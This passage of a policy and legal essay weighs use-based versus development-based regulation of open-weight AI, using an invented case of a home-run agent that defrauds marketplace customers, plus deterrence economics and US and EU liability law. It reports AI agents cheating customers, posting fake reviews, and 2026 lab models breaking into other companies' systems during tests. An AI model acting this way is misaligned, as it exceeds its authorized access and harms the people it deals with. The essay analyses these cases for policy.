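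Another complaint is that the cost of complying with regulation adds to large companies' advantage over startups. Perault argues that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to complicated rules, while startups cannot. Marcus replied that SB 1047's strictest duties applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and that anyone with that much money can fill out some paperwork and run a few tests. The newer state laws address the complaint more directly by reserving their fullest duties for developers with large revenues.

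Critics remain suspicious about who would benefit from regulating open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned of regulatory capture, in which large firms shape safety rules to keep out competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied wanting to ban open-weight models in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and supported mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with full exemptions for less capable ones. The journalist Mike Masnick, unpersuaded, replied two days later in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that the company had never released an open-weight model,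 and accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

These commercial motives are a reason to read both sides carefully, but they do not determine whether a given rule would work. A testing requirement that exempts small developers could still burden a large open-weight developer more than a closed one, because the open-weight developer cannot repair a released model if the test missed something.

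### Waiting for evidence

Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that nobody would truly understand the effects of advanced AI until someone had created it, so governments should not rush into regulation that might do more harm than the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made this caution more precise by proposing to measure an open model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if people can find the same explanation through a web search. They found that existing research was insufficient to determine the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

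Narayanan and Kapoor, who worked on that framework, reported that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws but substantial for sexual images made of people without their consent. NTIA's July 2024 report found too little evidence to justify restricting weights but did not rule out future restrictions, according to R Street's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*.

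Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, argues in *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst* (2024) that legislators should depart from existing law only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. He recalls that many people thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He also points out that fears of fake videos swinging the 2024 American presidential election had not come true.

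Those are fair examples of false alarms. But Casado also concludes that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", which does not follow from the research the argument relies on. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that too little work had been done to measure the risk, which does not mean the risk is low.

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed since then. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones, according to Hedlin. In September, Anthropic argued in a report that GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its report is not neutral. Still, a finding from early 2024 that open models add little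 to cyber risk is weak evidence about models that are only months behind the best.

By 2026 open-source advocates were less inclined to call the risk hypothetical. The July industry letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". It argues that people defending computer networks need models as capable as their attackers', and asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". The letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Others held to the older position. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, argued in the podcast *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet* (2026) that governments were rushing to regulate AI before they understood it, and that existing laws might already cover many of the risks.

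Amodei disputes the letter's assumption that wide access favours defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending a population takes years even when everything goes well. Amodei wants compulsory tests before release to settle such questions. a16z has moved some way towards this. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office could test models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human control, and that Congress could require developers of more powerful models to disclose basic facts about them. The firm wants its tests to inform policy, but like Amodei it would examine models before anyone has proved that they did harm.

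The request for demonstrated harms is hard to meet if, as Casper and colleagues note, the effects of open-weight models are difficult to track. If the agent in the invented case defrauds customers of a marketplace, their complaints to the police may look like any other complaints about an online seller. Official figures could show very few frauds by agents run at home only because nobody could tell which frauds involved one. Tests on models before release and experiments with agents in simulated markets avoid this problem, but they show only what a model can do, not how often people let it do so.

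### Hammers, cars and explosives

Advocates of use-based regulation tend to compare AI with goods that the law barely regulates before someone misuses them. Marcus instead compared it with explosives, which have many legitimate uses, such as mining, but are regulated well before any misuse. The law restricts what people may manufacture and who may buy it, and it requires firms to take basic care in making and distributing explosives and to file certain reports.

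Buytaert used the example of cars, which the law regulates at several levels. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, and drivers pass a test. States license bars and set alcohol limits for drivers, and many let a victim sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer. Other goods fall somewhere between the hammer and the explosive.

| Product | Rules on making it | Rules on selling or sharing it | Rules on using it |
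|---|---|---|---|
| Hammers | No special rules | No special rules | Laws against assault and murder |
| Printed works (US) | No licence needed | Limits on sales to minors | Laws on libel and false advertising |
| Encryption software (US) | No special rules | Export controls, much relaxed since the 1990s | Ordinary criminal law |
| Cars | Safety standards | Licences for dealers | Driving tests, alcohol limits |
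| Alcohol | Permits for distillers | Licences for bars, liability for serving drunk customers | Laws on drink-driving |
| Explosives | Required standards of care | Limits on buyers, duties to report | Ordinary criminal law |

How the law treats a dual-use product seems to depend partly on how much damage one person can do with it and how likely that person is to be caught. Someone who attacks a neighbour with a hammer has to be in the room, and usually hurts one person at a time. A driver is normally at the scene of a crash, in a vehicle with a number plate. But someone who plants a bomb can kill many people and be in another city when it goes off.

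The agent in the invented case does far less damage than a bomb, but its owner is just as absent. Its victims deal with it only under false names, and its owner does not know about the fraud.

The comparison with explosives has weaknesses. A factory has to make every stick of dynamite, and a dealer can ask for the buyer's name at every sale. Copying weights, by contrast, costs almost nothing, as the technology policy analyst Kristian Stout stresses in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), and copies are already distributed around the world. A rule on supplying models could therefore affect the first release much more than later copying. Models also have far more innocent uses than explosives do, so restricting them hinders more legitimate use.

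The hammer comparison also leaves out defective products. Hammers have no special legal code, but a manufacturer can still be liable if the head flies off while someone is hammering a nail. Under the product liability law described in the a16z guide, some courts hold a manufacturer responsible for a defective design if a safer one was economically feasible. Perault's hammer and Ng's guided bomb both involve a user who means to do harm. The owner in the invented case, however, wanted a profit, and the agent's fraud looks at least a little like the loose hammer head. A developer would reply, correctly, that the owner chose a goal with no limit and hardly ever checked on the agent.

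### Who is there to hold responsible?

Most of these arguments assume that the law can identify someone at the point of use. Howard assumes there is a deployer who tests the system and adds human oversight, and Perault assumes there is a criminal whom prosecutors can charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor see an advantage in closed models here, because a provider can review an account's past queries for malicious use, and the risk of suspension or prosecution might deter people. They consider this kind of review much easier than building safety into a model, since an analyst can judge hundreds of queries together. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Stout likewise wants policymakers to focus on the companies that provide access to models. These companies can see how customers open accounts, how they pay and what they ask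 for, and Stout suggests they may be the "least-cost avoiders", the parties able to prevent harm at the lowest cost.

Someone who runs a model on a home computer is both its host and its user, and would have to report on themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper that opposes restricting access to models, acknowledges that liability gives commercial actors incentives but leaves "non-commercial misuse unaddressed". Amodei made a similar objection to banning American businesses from using Chinese models, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and it also applies to use-based rules that only legitimate businesses would follow.

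Some advocates value open weights because nobody can watch the user. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, calls them "the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism". But the privacy that protects an activist from the government also makes it hard for the government to find a swindler. Advocates who also want misusers punished need a way to do that without giving up users' privacy.

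The complaint about computing thresholds still applies even if nobody can identify the user. Thresholds can still be badly chosen, and paperwork still burdens small firms more than large ones. These are reasons to draft development-based rules carefully, but they do not show that use-based rules would work.

The argument from context still partly holds, because a bank can stop a suspicious payment, and an email service can block a fraudulent message, without knowing who sent it. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society", since everyone has to adapt to other people's misuse.

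Howard is still right that developers cannot control what strangers do with their models, but exempting developers now has a different effect. If a court can reach the deployer, the deployer pays instead of the developer; otherwise, the victims bear the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor call the question of responsibility "extremely messy". They think that developers should morally bear some of the costs of harmful use, because they profit from beneficial use, but that there is no legal way to make them do so.

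Perault's argument is weakened the most, because fraud remains a crime but a prosecutor needs someone to charge. In the hypothetical case, investigators would start on day 250 with a list of false names. The extra staff and training that a16z recommends would help only if investigators could trace the agent to its owner.

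## When does the threat of punishment or damages prevent harm?

A court can act against the deployer in the invented case only after the fraud is discovered. But the threat of punishment or a lawsuit might make the deployer more careful from the start, which economists call deterrence. Their theory of when to expect deterrence largely supports the open-source advocates if the deployer is a big company, but much less if it is one person using false names.

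### Expected punishment

The standard theory treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time. They weigh the gain against the expected punishment, which is the chance of conviction multiplied by the severity of the punishment. A 10% chance of a $5,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $50,000 fine both give an expected punishment of $500.

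Convicting more offenders requires more public spending on police officers, judges and juries, whereas a bigger fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. If offenders cared only about the expected punishment, the cheapest policy would be to catch hardly anyone and punish those few very severely. Becker suggests that this saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture.

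The same policy may not work for agents, because a large fine deters only people who could pay it, even though a legislature can raise a penalty far more easily than the police can trace a false name.

### People who cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when people can't pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful that person is.

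Shavell (2005) puts the argument in symbols in his survey *Liability for Accidents*. Let x be what a person spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, and h the harm if it happens. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible, which means spending another dollar on care whenever it prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. Under strict liability, people must pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Someone who can afford to pay h therefore faces the same total as society and chooses the same level of care. Someone whose assets, y, are less than h faces x + p(x)y and chooses less care, or none if y is small enough.

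Most accident law uses a negligence rule instead, under which people pay only if they took less care than a court thinks they should have. This gives people with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because adequate care frees them from liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely.

Some people also escape liability because nobody finds them or nobody sues. If a court holds someone liable only a fraction q of the time, the expected payment shrinks in proportion. The usual remedy, according to Shavell's survey, is to raise damages from h, the amount of the harm, to h divided by q, so that the payments people do make cover the ones they avoid. The survey recommends this for a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, but not for one that causes harm openly.

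In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticize economists for tending to treat people who can't be found and people who can't pay as a single problem. The distinction matters here because higher damages may well deter a rich person who is hard to find, but they won't deter someone who can't pay them.

### The invented case in numbers

The deployer in the invented case has little money relative to the harm and is hard to find. Suppose spending $10,000 to supervise the agent would remove the 10% risk of fraud and the $200,000 of expected harm that comes with it. Society would gain a net $190,000.

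Suppose also that investigators have a 5% chance of identifying the deployer (this number is invented, like the others, and the real rate has to be measured). The deployer then expects to pay 10% × 5% × $100,000 = $500. Spending $10,000 to avoid that expected loss looks like a waste of money.

Better investigation alone would not be enough. Even if investigators were certain to identify the deployer, the expected payment would rise to $10,000 (10% of $100,000), and the precaution would only just break even. The table shows the expected payment for two levels of wealth.

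| Deployer's assets | 5% chance of identification | 50% chance | Certain identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $500 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $2 million | $10,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

A deployer's expected payment equals the expected harm only if the deployer has $2 million and is certain to be found. In this example, limited assets and anonymity each divide that payment by twenty, so a policy that completely eliminated one of these problems would still leave the payment at a twentieth of the expected harm.

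Making up for the missed cases would mean dividing the $2 million in damages by 5%, raising them to $40 million. A company with $50 million that had hidden its agent might take that threat seriously. This deployer has only $100,000 to lose either way, so the expected payment stays at $500.

The damages a deployer stands to pay also stop growing early in the fraud. At $8,000 a day, the losses pass $100,000 on the thirteenth day. A deployer who discovered the fraud that day would lose no more in damages by letting it run until day 250.

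A negligence rule prevents harm somewhat better than strict liability, but only if investigators can find the deployer. A cheaper precaution might cost $7,000 and halve the risk of fraud. If the deployer were certain to be identified, this precaution would save it $5,000 in expected damages under strict liability, which is less than the precaution costs. Under a negligence rule, the precaution would save the full $10,000 if a court accepted it as adequate care, so the deployer would take it. With a 5% chance of identification, it could save at most $500 under either rule.

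These sums apply to a deployer who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk. Many people would supervise an agent because they don't want to defraud strangers, and a cautious person would pay more than $500 to avoid even a small chance of ruin. But the deployer in these sums also knows about the 10% chance of fraud, whereas someone who trusts the agent completely expects to pay nothing. The sums also leave out the agent's earnings, and carelessness would be even more attractive if the deployer could keep some of the proceeds of an undetected fraud.

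Shavell expects people with few assets to buy too little insurance or none, even though insurance is the usual answer to a loss that a person could not afford, because they would be paying mostly for other people's benefit. If a deployer with $100,000 in assets bought $2 million of cover, $1.9 million of it would cover losses that the deployer could never have paid.

The law could make insurance compulsory. At a fair price, full cover for this agent would cost $200,000, which the deployer does not have. An insurer that could verify the $10,000 precaution would charge far less if the deployer took it, so the deployer would have to make the agent safer or not run it. But if the insurer could not check, compulsory cover might make matters worse, because a fully insured deployer has no money at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that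 requiring people to hold a minimum level of assets can exclude some who should be allowed to take part.

A tax on risky activity has a similar appeal. In an example from Shavell's survey, a firm with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. It could not pay for all of that harm, but it could pay a $10,000 tax equal to the expected harm. The invented agent, however, is so likely to do damage that a tax equal to the expected harm would be twice the deployer's wealth. And neither a tax office nor an insurer can charge for an agent it doesn't know about.

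### Prison, and the chance of getting caught

A criminal penalty can deter someone who has no money to pay damages, because that person can still lose time in prison. Becker puts a monetary value on a prison sentence by adding the earnings that the prisoner gives up to the value that the prisoner places on lost freedom, and he gives less weight to later years.

In the invented case, there is a 0.5% chance that the agent commits fraud and investigators then identify the deployer. For a $10,000 precaution to be worthwhile to the deployer, the punishment would have to be as bad as losing $2 million. Taking all the deployer's assets would account for $100,000. If the deployer would give up $200,000 to avoid a year in prison, and every year counted equally, the remaining $1.9 million would require a sentence of nine and a half years. With a 50% chance of identification, six months in prison and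 the loss of all assets would be enough.

That prison sentence would make only this one precaution worthwhile. If the chance of identification is 5%, the sentence would have to be about 200 years for the deployer to face the full $200,000 of expected harm.

Prison is also more expensive than a fine, which moves money from one person to another. A prison sentence hurts the prisoner and makes everyone else pay for guards and buildings. A court can't imprison someone for fraud merely because an AI agent committed it, so the threat of prison depends heavily on how the law treats a deployer who never intended the crime.

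Some evidence suggests that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. Becker reports early work by Smigel and Ehrlich that compared figures for seven serious crimes, including robbery, burglary and car theft, across American states. Crime was lower where convictions were more likely and where punishments were heavier, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. Neither effect was very large, as a 10% increase in the likelihood of conviction or in the punishment generally went with a fall of less than 10% in offences.

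Becker infers that offenders, on balance, like taking risks. A rare, heavy punishment deters such people less than a frequent, lighter one with the same expected value. This weakens the case for trying to save money on enforcement by catching few offenders and punishing them very heavily.

The evidence is old, and fraud was not among the seven crimes. Comparisons between states can also mislead, since high crime may overstretch a state's police and so reduce convictions. A panel of the US National Research Council, set up in 1978 to review research on deterrence, concluded only that the evidence supported a deterrent effect more than it supported the absence of one. Still, if people who run agents at home resemble the offenders in these studies, very long sentences would deter them less than the arithmetic above suggests. In that case, a16z's call for more money and training for investigators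 is a better idea than a new law with a very high maximum penalty, provided that investigators can use the money to identify offenders.

### Liability or safety rules

Instead of threatening people with punishment or damages for causing harm, a government can tell them in advance what precautions to take. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine which approach works better.

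The choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors. The first is who knows more about the risk. A regulator that knows less than the people it regulates may demand useless precautions and miss good ones, whereas liability leaves the choice of precautions to the people who understand the activity. The second and third are whether those people could pay for the harm and whether they would face a lawsuit. The fourth is administrative cost. Courts are needed only when someone is hurt, while inspectors have to check careful people as well as careless ones.

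The factors give quite different results for the three kinds of deployer below. The small firm is a registered business with a few hundred thousand dollars and little insurance.

| Factor | Large firm | Small firm | Anonymous individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Favours liability: the firm has its own tests and records | Mixed: it knows its business, but perhaps not the model | Mixed: the individual chose the goal and tools but may never have tested the agent |
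| Ability to pay $2 million | Favours liability | Favours safety rules or compulsory insurance | Favours safety rules |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Favours liability: it has an address and staff | Mostly favours liability, though the firm could close down first | Favours safety rules |
| Administrative cost | Favours liability | Favours liability | Mixed: tracing one culprit is expensive, but so is inspecting private computers |

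The theory supports nearly all of the open-source advocates' case when the user is a large firm. A bank that runs thousands of agents knows far more than any legislature about which transactions need a human check. If it expects to pay for whatever goes wrong, it has good reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it. Strict liability also gives the bank a reason to consider how many agents to run, which a negligence rule or a list of required precautions usually does not. Shavell concludes that society has broadly chosen sensibly between liability and regulation, leaving typical accidents to the courts and directly regulating many serious hazards to health and the environment.

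Even so, lawsuits can deter too much. Schwartzstein and Shleifer study courts and regulators that both make mistakes, and find that replacing lawsuits with regulation may be efficient when an activity benefits society more than it could harm it. A developer worried about unpredictable juries might prefer a clear safety rule for the same reason.

The small firm is a case for using both liability and regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), finds that neither alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators lack knowledge and some people who cause harm cannot pay for it or are never sued. Using the two together is generally better.

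Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. They show that negligence liability on its own works badly under uncertainty, because people who can't predict how much care a court will demand may take too much or too little. A safety rule can correct this, and it should require less when liability also applies than it would alone. For a small firm with a trading agent, this might mean a compulsory spending cap, with the courts left to judge everything else. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a later comment with the same title, found a gap in the argument and filled it with one mild extra assumption.

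The anonymous individual scores badly on the two factors that matter most for deterrence, which seems to point to safety rules. Rules do have one advantage, because officials can punish someone for breaking them whether or not harm follows. Suppose the law required the $10,000 precaution and inspectors caught 5% of the people who skipped it. A penalty equivalent to $200,000 would make the precaution worthwhile. If officials could punish people only after a fraud, which happens just 10% of the time, the penalty would have to be $2 million. The deployer's assets and six months in prison would together be enough to make up the $200,000 penalty.

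But 5% is probably optimistic for a rule of this kind, because before the fraud there is no victim to complain. Inspectors can easily check the height of a factory's smokestacks, to use an example from Shavell's survey, but it is far harder to check whether someone reviews transactions every week on a home computer. If officials can't observe the deployer, a safety rule has to apply to someone they can observe, such as the payment company that holds the agent's account or the developer that released the model.

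## What does existing law say about a person whose agent does harm unasked?

Suppose investigators trace the false names in the invented case to the person who started the agent. That person admits running it but says, truthfully, that its instruction was to make money and nobody told it to cheat. The victims would have a fair chance of winning damages, though not on every kind of claim. A prosecutor would have a much harder time, because fraud and computer crime both depend on the accused's state of mind.

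### Intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states have drawn on, ranks four such states of mind from most to least blameworthy.

| State of mind | Meaning | When it would fit the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, or intent | The person wants the result | The deployer set up the agent to defraud customers |
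| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result | The deployer saw the agent selling goods it did not have and left it running |
| Recklessness | The person knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it | The deployer knew that such agents often cheat and gave this one a payment account anyway |
| Negligence | The person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | The deployer never considered that the agent might cheat |

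Neither of the top two rows applies when the deployer starts the agent. The usual federal charge for fraud by email is wire fraud, which requires an intent to defraud. Some courts infer that intent when people make statements without caring whether they are true, but this deployer neither wrote nor read the agent's messages.

Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books", and advocates of use-based regulation agree. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* accepts this but doubts that existing criminal law is adequate for agents, because so much of it depends on a culpable state of mind.

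Prosecutors can sometimes overcome a defendant's ignorance by showing willful blindness, meaning that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the incriminating facts, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. Rarely checking on an agent probably doesn't qualify, but a deployer who noticed complaints arriving and told the agent to delete them unread would be at much greater legal risk.

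A deployer's state of mind can also change while the agent runs. Suppose the deployer reads a complaint on day 60, works out what the agent has been doing, and keeps collecting the money. The first $480,000 of losses would still be unintended, but a prosecutor could treat the remaining $1.52 million as knowing fraud. This gives deployers an unfortunate reason not to check what their agents are doing.

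Using false names might be easier to prosecute than the fraud. If the deployer lied to a bank or payment company to open the accounts, the lie can itself be a crime, and the deployer certainly intended it. But the penalty would reflect the lie and perhaps only a small part of the $2 million.

### When laboratories' agents broke into other companies

In 2026 the same problem arose at some of the world's largest AI companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The models took about 17,000 actions in under two days without direct human instruction, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Meta disclosed a break-in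 at one company, and in September the Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May, according to *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026).

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incident would make them read like an indictment that contained the defendant's own confession. But Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found lawyers and former officials divided over whether anyone could be charged.

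They mostly disagreed about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The act does not require malice or profit, as the legal news site Above the Law points out, but it does require the accused to have acted "knowingly" or "intentionally". In guidance that Johnson quotes, the Justice Department tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that defendants knew at the time the facts that made their access unauthorized. No human at these companies told an agent to enter anyone else's network. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, would not bring a CFAA charge under the present wording.

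Cohen and colleagues think a charge is possible under an offence that applies when someone "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test their hacking ability but left them a restricted link to the outside world. A prosecutor could call that reckless disregard of a known risk.

Recklessness in this offence concerns the damage, but the access must still be intentional, and that intent seems to be missing. The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program damaged computers across a network without further direction from him. In a 2021 case, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage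 to a car. Morris and Porsche both deliberately sent software into other people's machines and were surprised by what it did there, whereas the laboratories say they never meant to enter the victims' systems.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, argues that the first company could say it did not know its agents might hack someone, but that after a second, third or fourth incident nobody can. This is a good argument that a later company was reckless. It is weaker as an argument that the company acted knowingly, because knowing that agents sometimes break into other systems is different from being practically certain that this one will.

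The government has been inconsistent about whom to pursue. An executive order of June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". But FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the government cannot punish people who lawfully create something that a criminal then alters and spreads, according to the Associated Press report *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). The FBI had announced no investigation of the laboratories when the report appeared on 24 September.

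Patel was describing how the FBI should spend its resources, and a prosecutor could read the law more broadly. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the department has statutes it can use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Still, Patel's approach is close to what open-source advocates want, because it would leave the developer of a lawfully released model alone and concentrate on criminals. The deployer in the invented case is not obviously a criminal. If prosecutors hesitate over companies that deliberately tested agents' hacking skills, they will probably hesitate more over someone who only asked for a profit.

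### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent does it?

An appeals court has partly settled whether an agent's act counts as its user's. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and a district court ordered the company to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts. The appeals court overturned that order in August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Judge Milan Smith wrote that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers with its help.

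The ruling was preliminary and limited to the facts before the court. But it suits use-based regulation rather well, because the court treated the person who puts an agent to work as the person who acts. The argument would be even stronger for an agent on a home computer, which, unlike Perplexity's assistant, does not rely on a company's servers for instructions.

But the users in that case had asked the assistant to go to Amazon. Perplexity argued that its software had no intent "apart from what the user directs it to do". If an agent broke in somewhere unasked, that argument would mean nobody had the intent the CFAA requires. The court did not draw that conclusion. One of the judges, John Hinderaker, asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

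The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could criminalise ordinary people who used the assistant. A home deployer could invoke the same rule. California's equivalent statute is a little wider because it also covers someone who causes a computer "to be accessed", but that person must still act knowingly.

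### Is an unlimited goal reckless?

To find the deployer reckless, a jury would normally also have to decide that ignoring the risk was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person behaves. An instruction to make as much money as possible does not prove that by itself. Managers tell sales staff to sell as much as they can, and this is not usually considered reckless. The comparison is imperfect, though, because sales staff know they could go to prison for cheating and usually have a supervisor.

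The goal is stronger evidence when considered with the rest of the setup. This deployer gave the agent a payment account and no end date, and seldom checked on it. A $10,000 precaution would have removed $200,000 of expected harm, so the deployer would have difficulty persuading a jury that the risk was justified.

Proving what the deployer knew would be harder. A prosecutor could point to Andon Labs' published vending-machine tests, in which maximizing agents cheated their suppliers, or to warnings from lawyers. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) told clients in July that a rogue agent need not be malicious and may simply pursue its assigned goal by unauthorised methods. But recklessness depends on what the deployer knew. The charge would be plausible if the deployer had read about the tests or had once caught the agent lying to a customer. A deployer who assumed that the agent would behave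 was only negligent.

A limited goal could be evidence for the defence. Someone who told an agent to earn $500, capped its spending and read its messages each week would look careful even if the agent cheated a customer to reach the target. An unlimited goal is therefore relevant mostly because the deployer could easily have taken precautions like these.

Even a finding of recklessness might not lead to a conviction, because wire fraud requires intent and the CFAA's reckless-damage offence requires intentional access. A legislature could make it a crime to run an agent recklessly. Until one does, recklessness probably matters more in civil cases, where many states allow punitive damages for it, though a person with $100,000 could not pay those either.

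### What the victims could claim

Victims can sue without proving a crime, and they usually only have to show that their account is more likely true than not. The Amazon ruling does not rule out such suits, because the court expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions under tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

Negligence is the most natural claim. The victims would have to show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused their loss. Much depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Uren describes the laboratories' break-ins as closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make those creating the technology "liable for what they build and generate". A court could reason in the same way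 about someone who runs an agent, without having to decide whether the agent had intentions.

Many American courts also restrict negligence claims by people who have lost only money, unless they had some special relationship with the person at fault. This is partly because financial losses can spread almost without limit. If an agent's mistake caused a warehouse fire, the owner could claim for the building, but a customer whom the agent cheated out of $300 might need another basis for a claim.

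Contract law would often provide a claim. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, an automated system can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed what it did. A buyer who paid for goods and received nothing could therefore sue the deployer for breach of contract without proving any state of mind. This claim would suit most of the agent's customers, but it would not help a rival seller whose business the agent had ruined with fake reviews.

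Victims could also argue for strict liability, which the law imposes on certain dangerous activities, such as blasting. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared the laboratories to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Traditional law is stricter than this comparison suggests, because the owner of a wild animal is generally liable for the harm it does even if the cage was securely locked.

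Courts deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous usually consider how serious the harm could be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, and how common the activity is. Running a trading agent would probably not qualify, because spending caps and regular checks can greatly reduce the danger and agents are becoming common. The doctrine has also mainly concerned physical harm, so an agent that could damage a water system would be a stronger candidate than one that cheats customers. Courts would most likely judge the deployer in the invented case by ordinary fault.

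Liability for defamation also depends on fault. Suppose the agent posts, under a false name, that a competing shop sells stolen goods. If that is untrue and harms the shop's reputation, the owner may have a claim. American law generally requires a private plaintiff to show that the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true, and a deployer who let an agent post accusations unread might well have been negligent. Public officials and public figures must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A deployer who never read the post had no opportunity to doubt it, so supervising the agent less gives the deployer a better defence against these plaintiffs.

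In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in an early case about a hosted model. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued the company after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. The journalist who received the accusation had not believed it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that the system could make mistakes. Readers get no such warning from an agent that posts under an ordinary human name.

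### Laws written for deployers

Fraud, negligence and defamation law predate AI. The European Union, Colorado and Texas have since passed laws that expressly regulate people who use AI, so one might expect those laws to deal better with harm that an agent does unasked.

The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, but excludes use "in the course of a personal non-professional activity" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Article 2(10), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also exempts individuals from obligations under the act when their use is "purely personal". The exclusion protects someone who uses AI to plan a holiday, but it would also seem to cover someone who uses an agent against a former partner, or has it promote a cause, without seeking to make money.

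The deployer in the invented case would have trouble calling 250 days of trading for profit a purely personal activity, but few of the act's duties would apply. Most of its requirements for deployers concern high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job or loan applicants. The act's ban on harmful manipulation seems more likely to apply. It covers deceptive techniques that have the *effect* of distorting people's decisions and causing significant harm, so an authority might not have to prove that the deployer wanted that result. But the techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and it is unclear whose purpose counts when an agent invents the deception.

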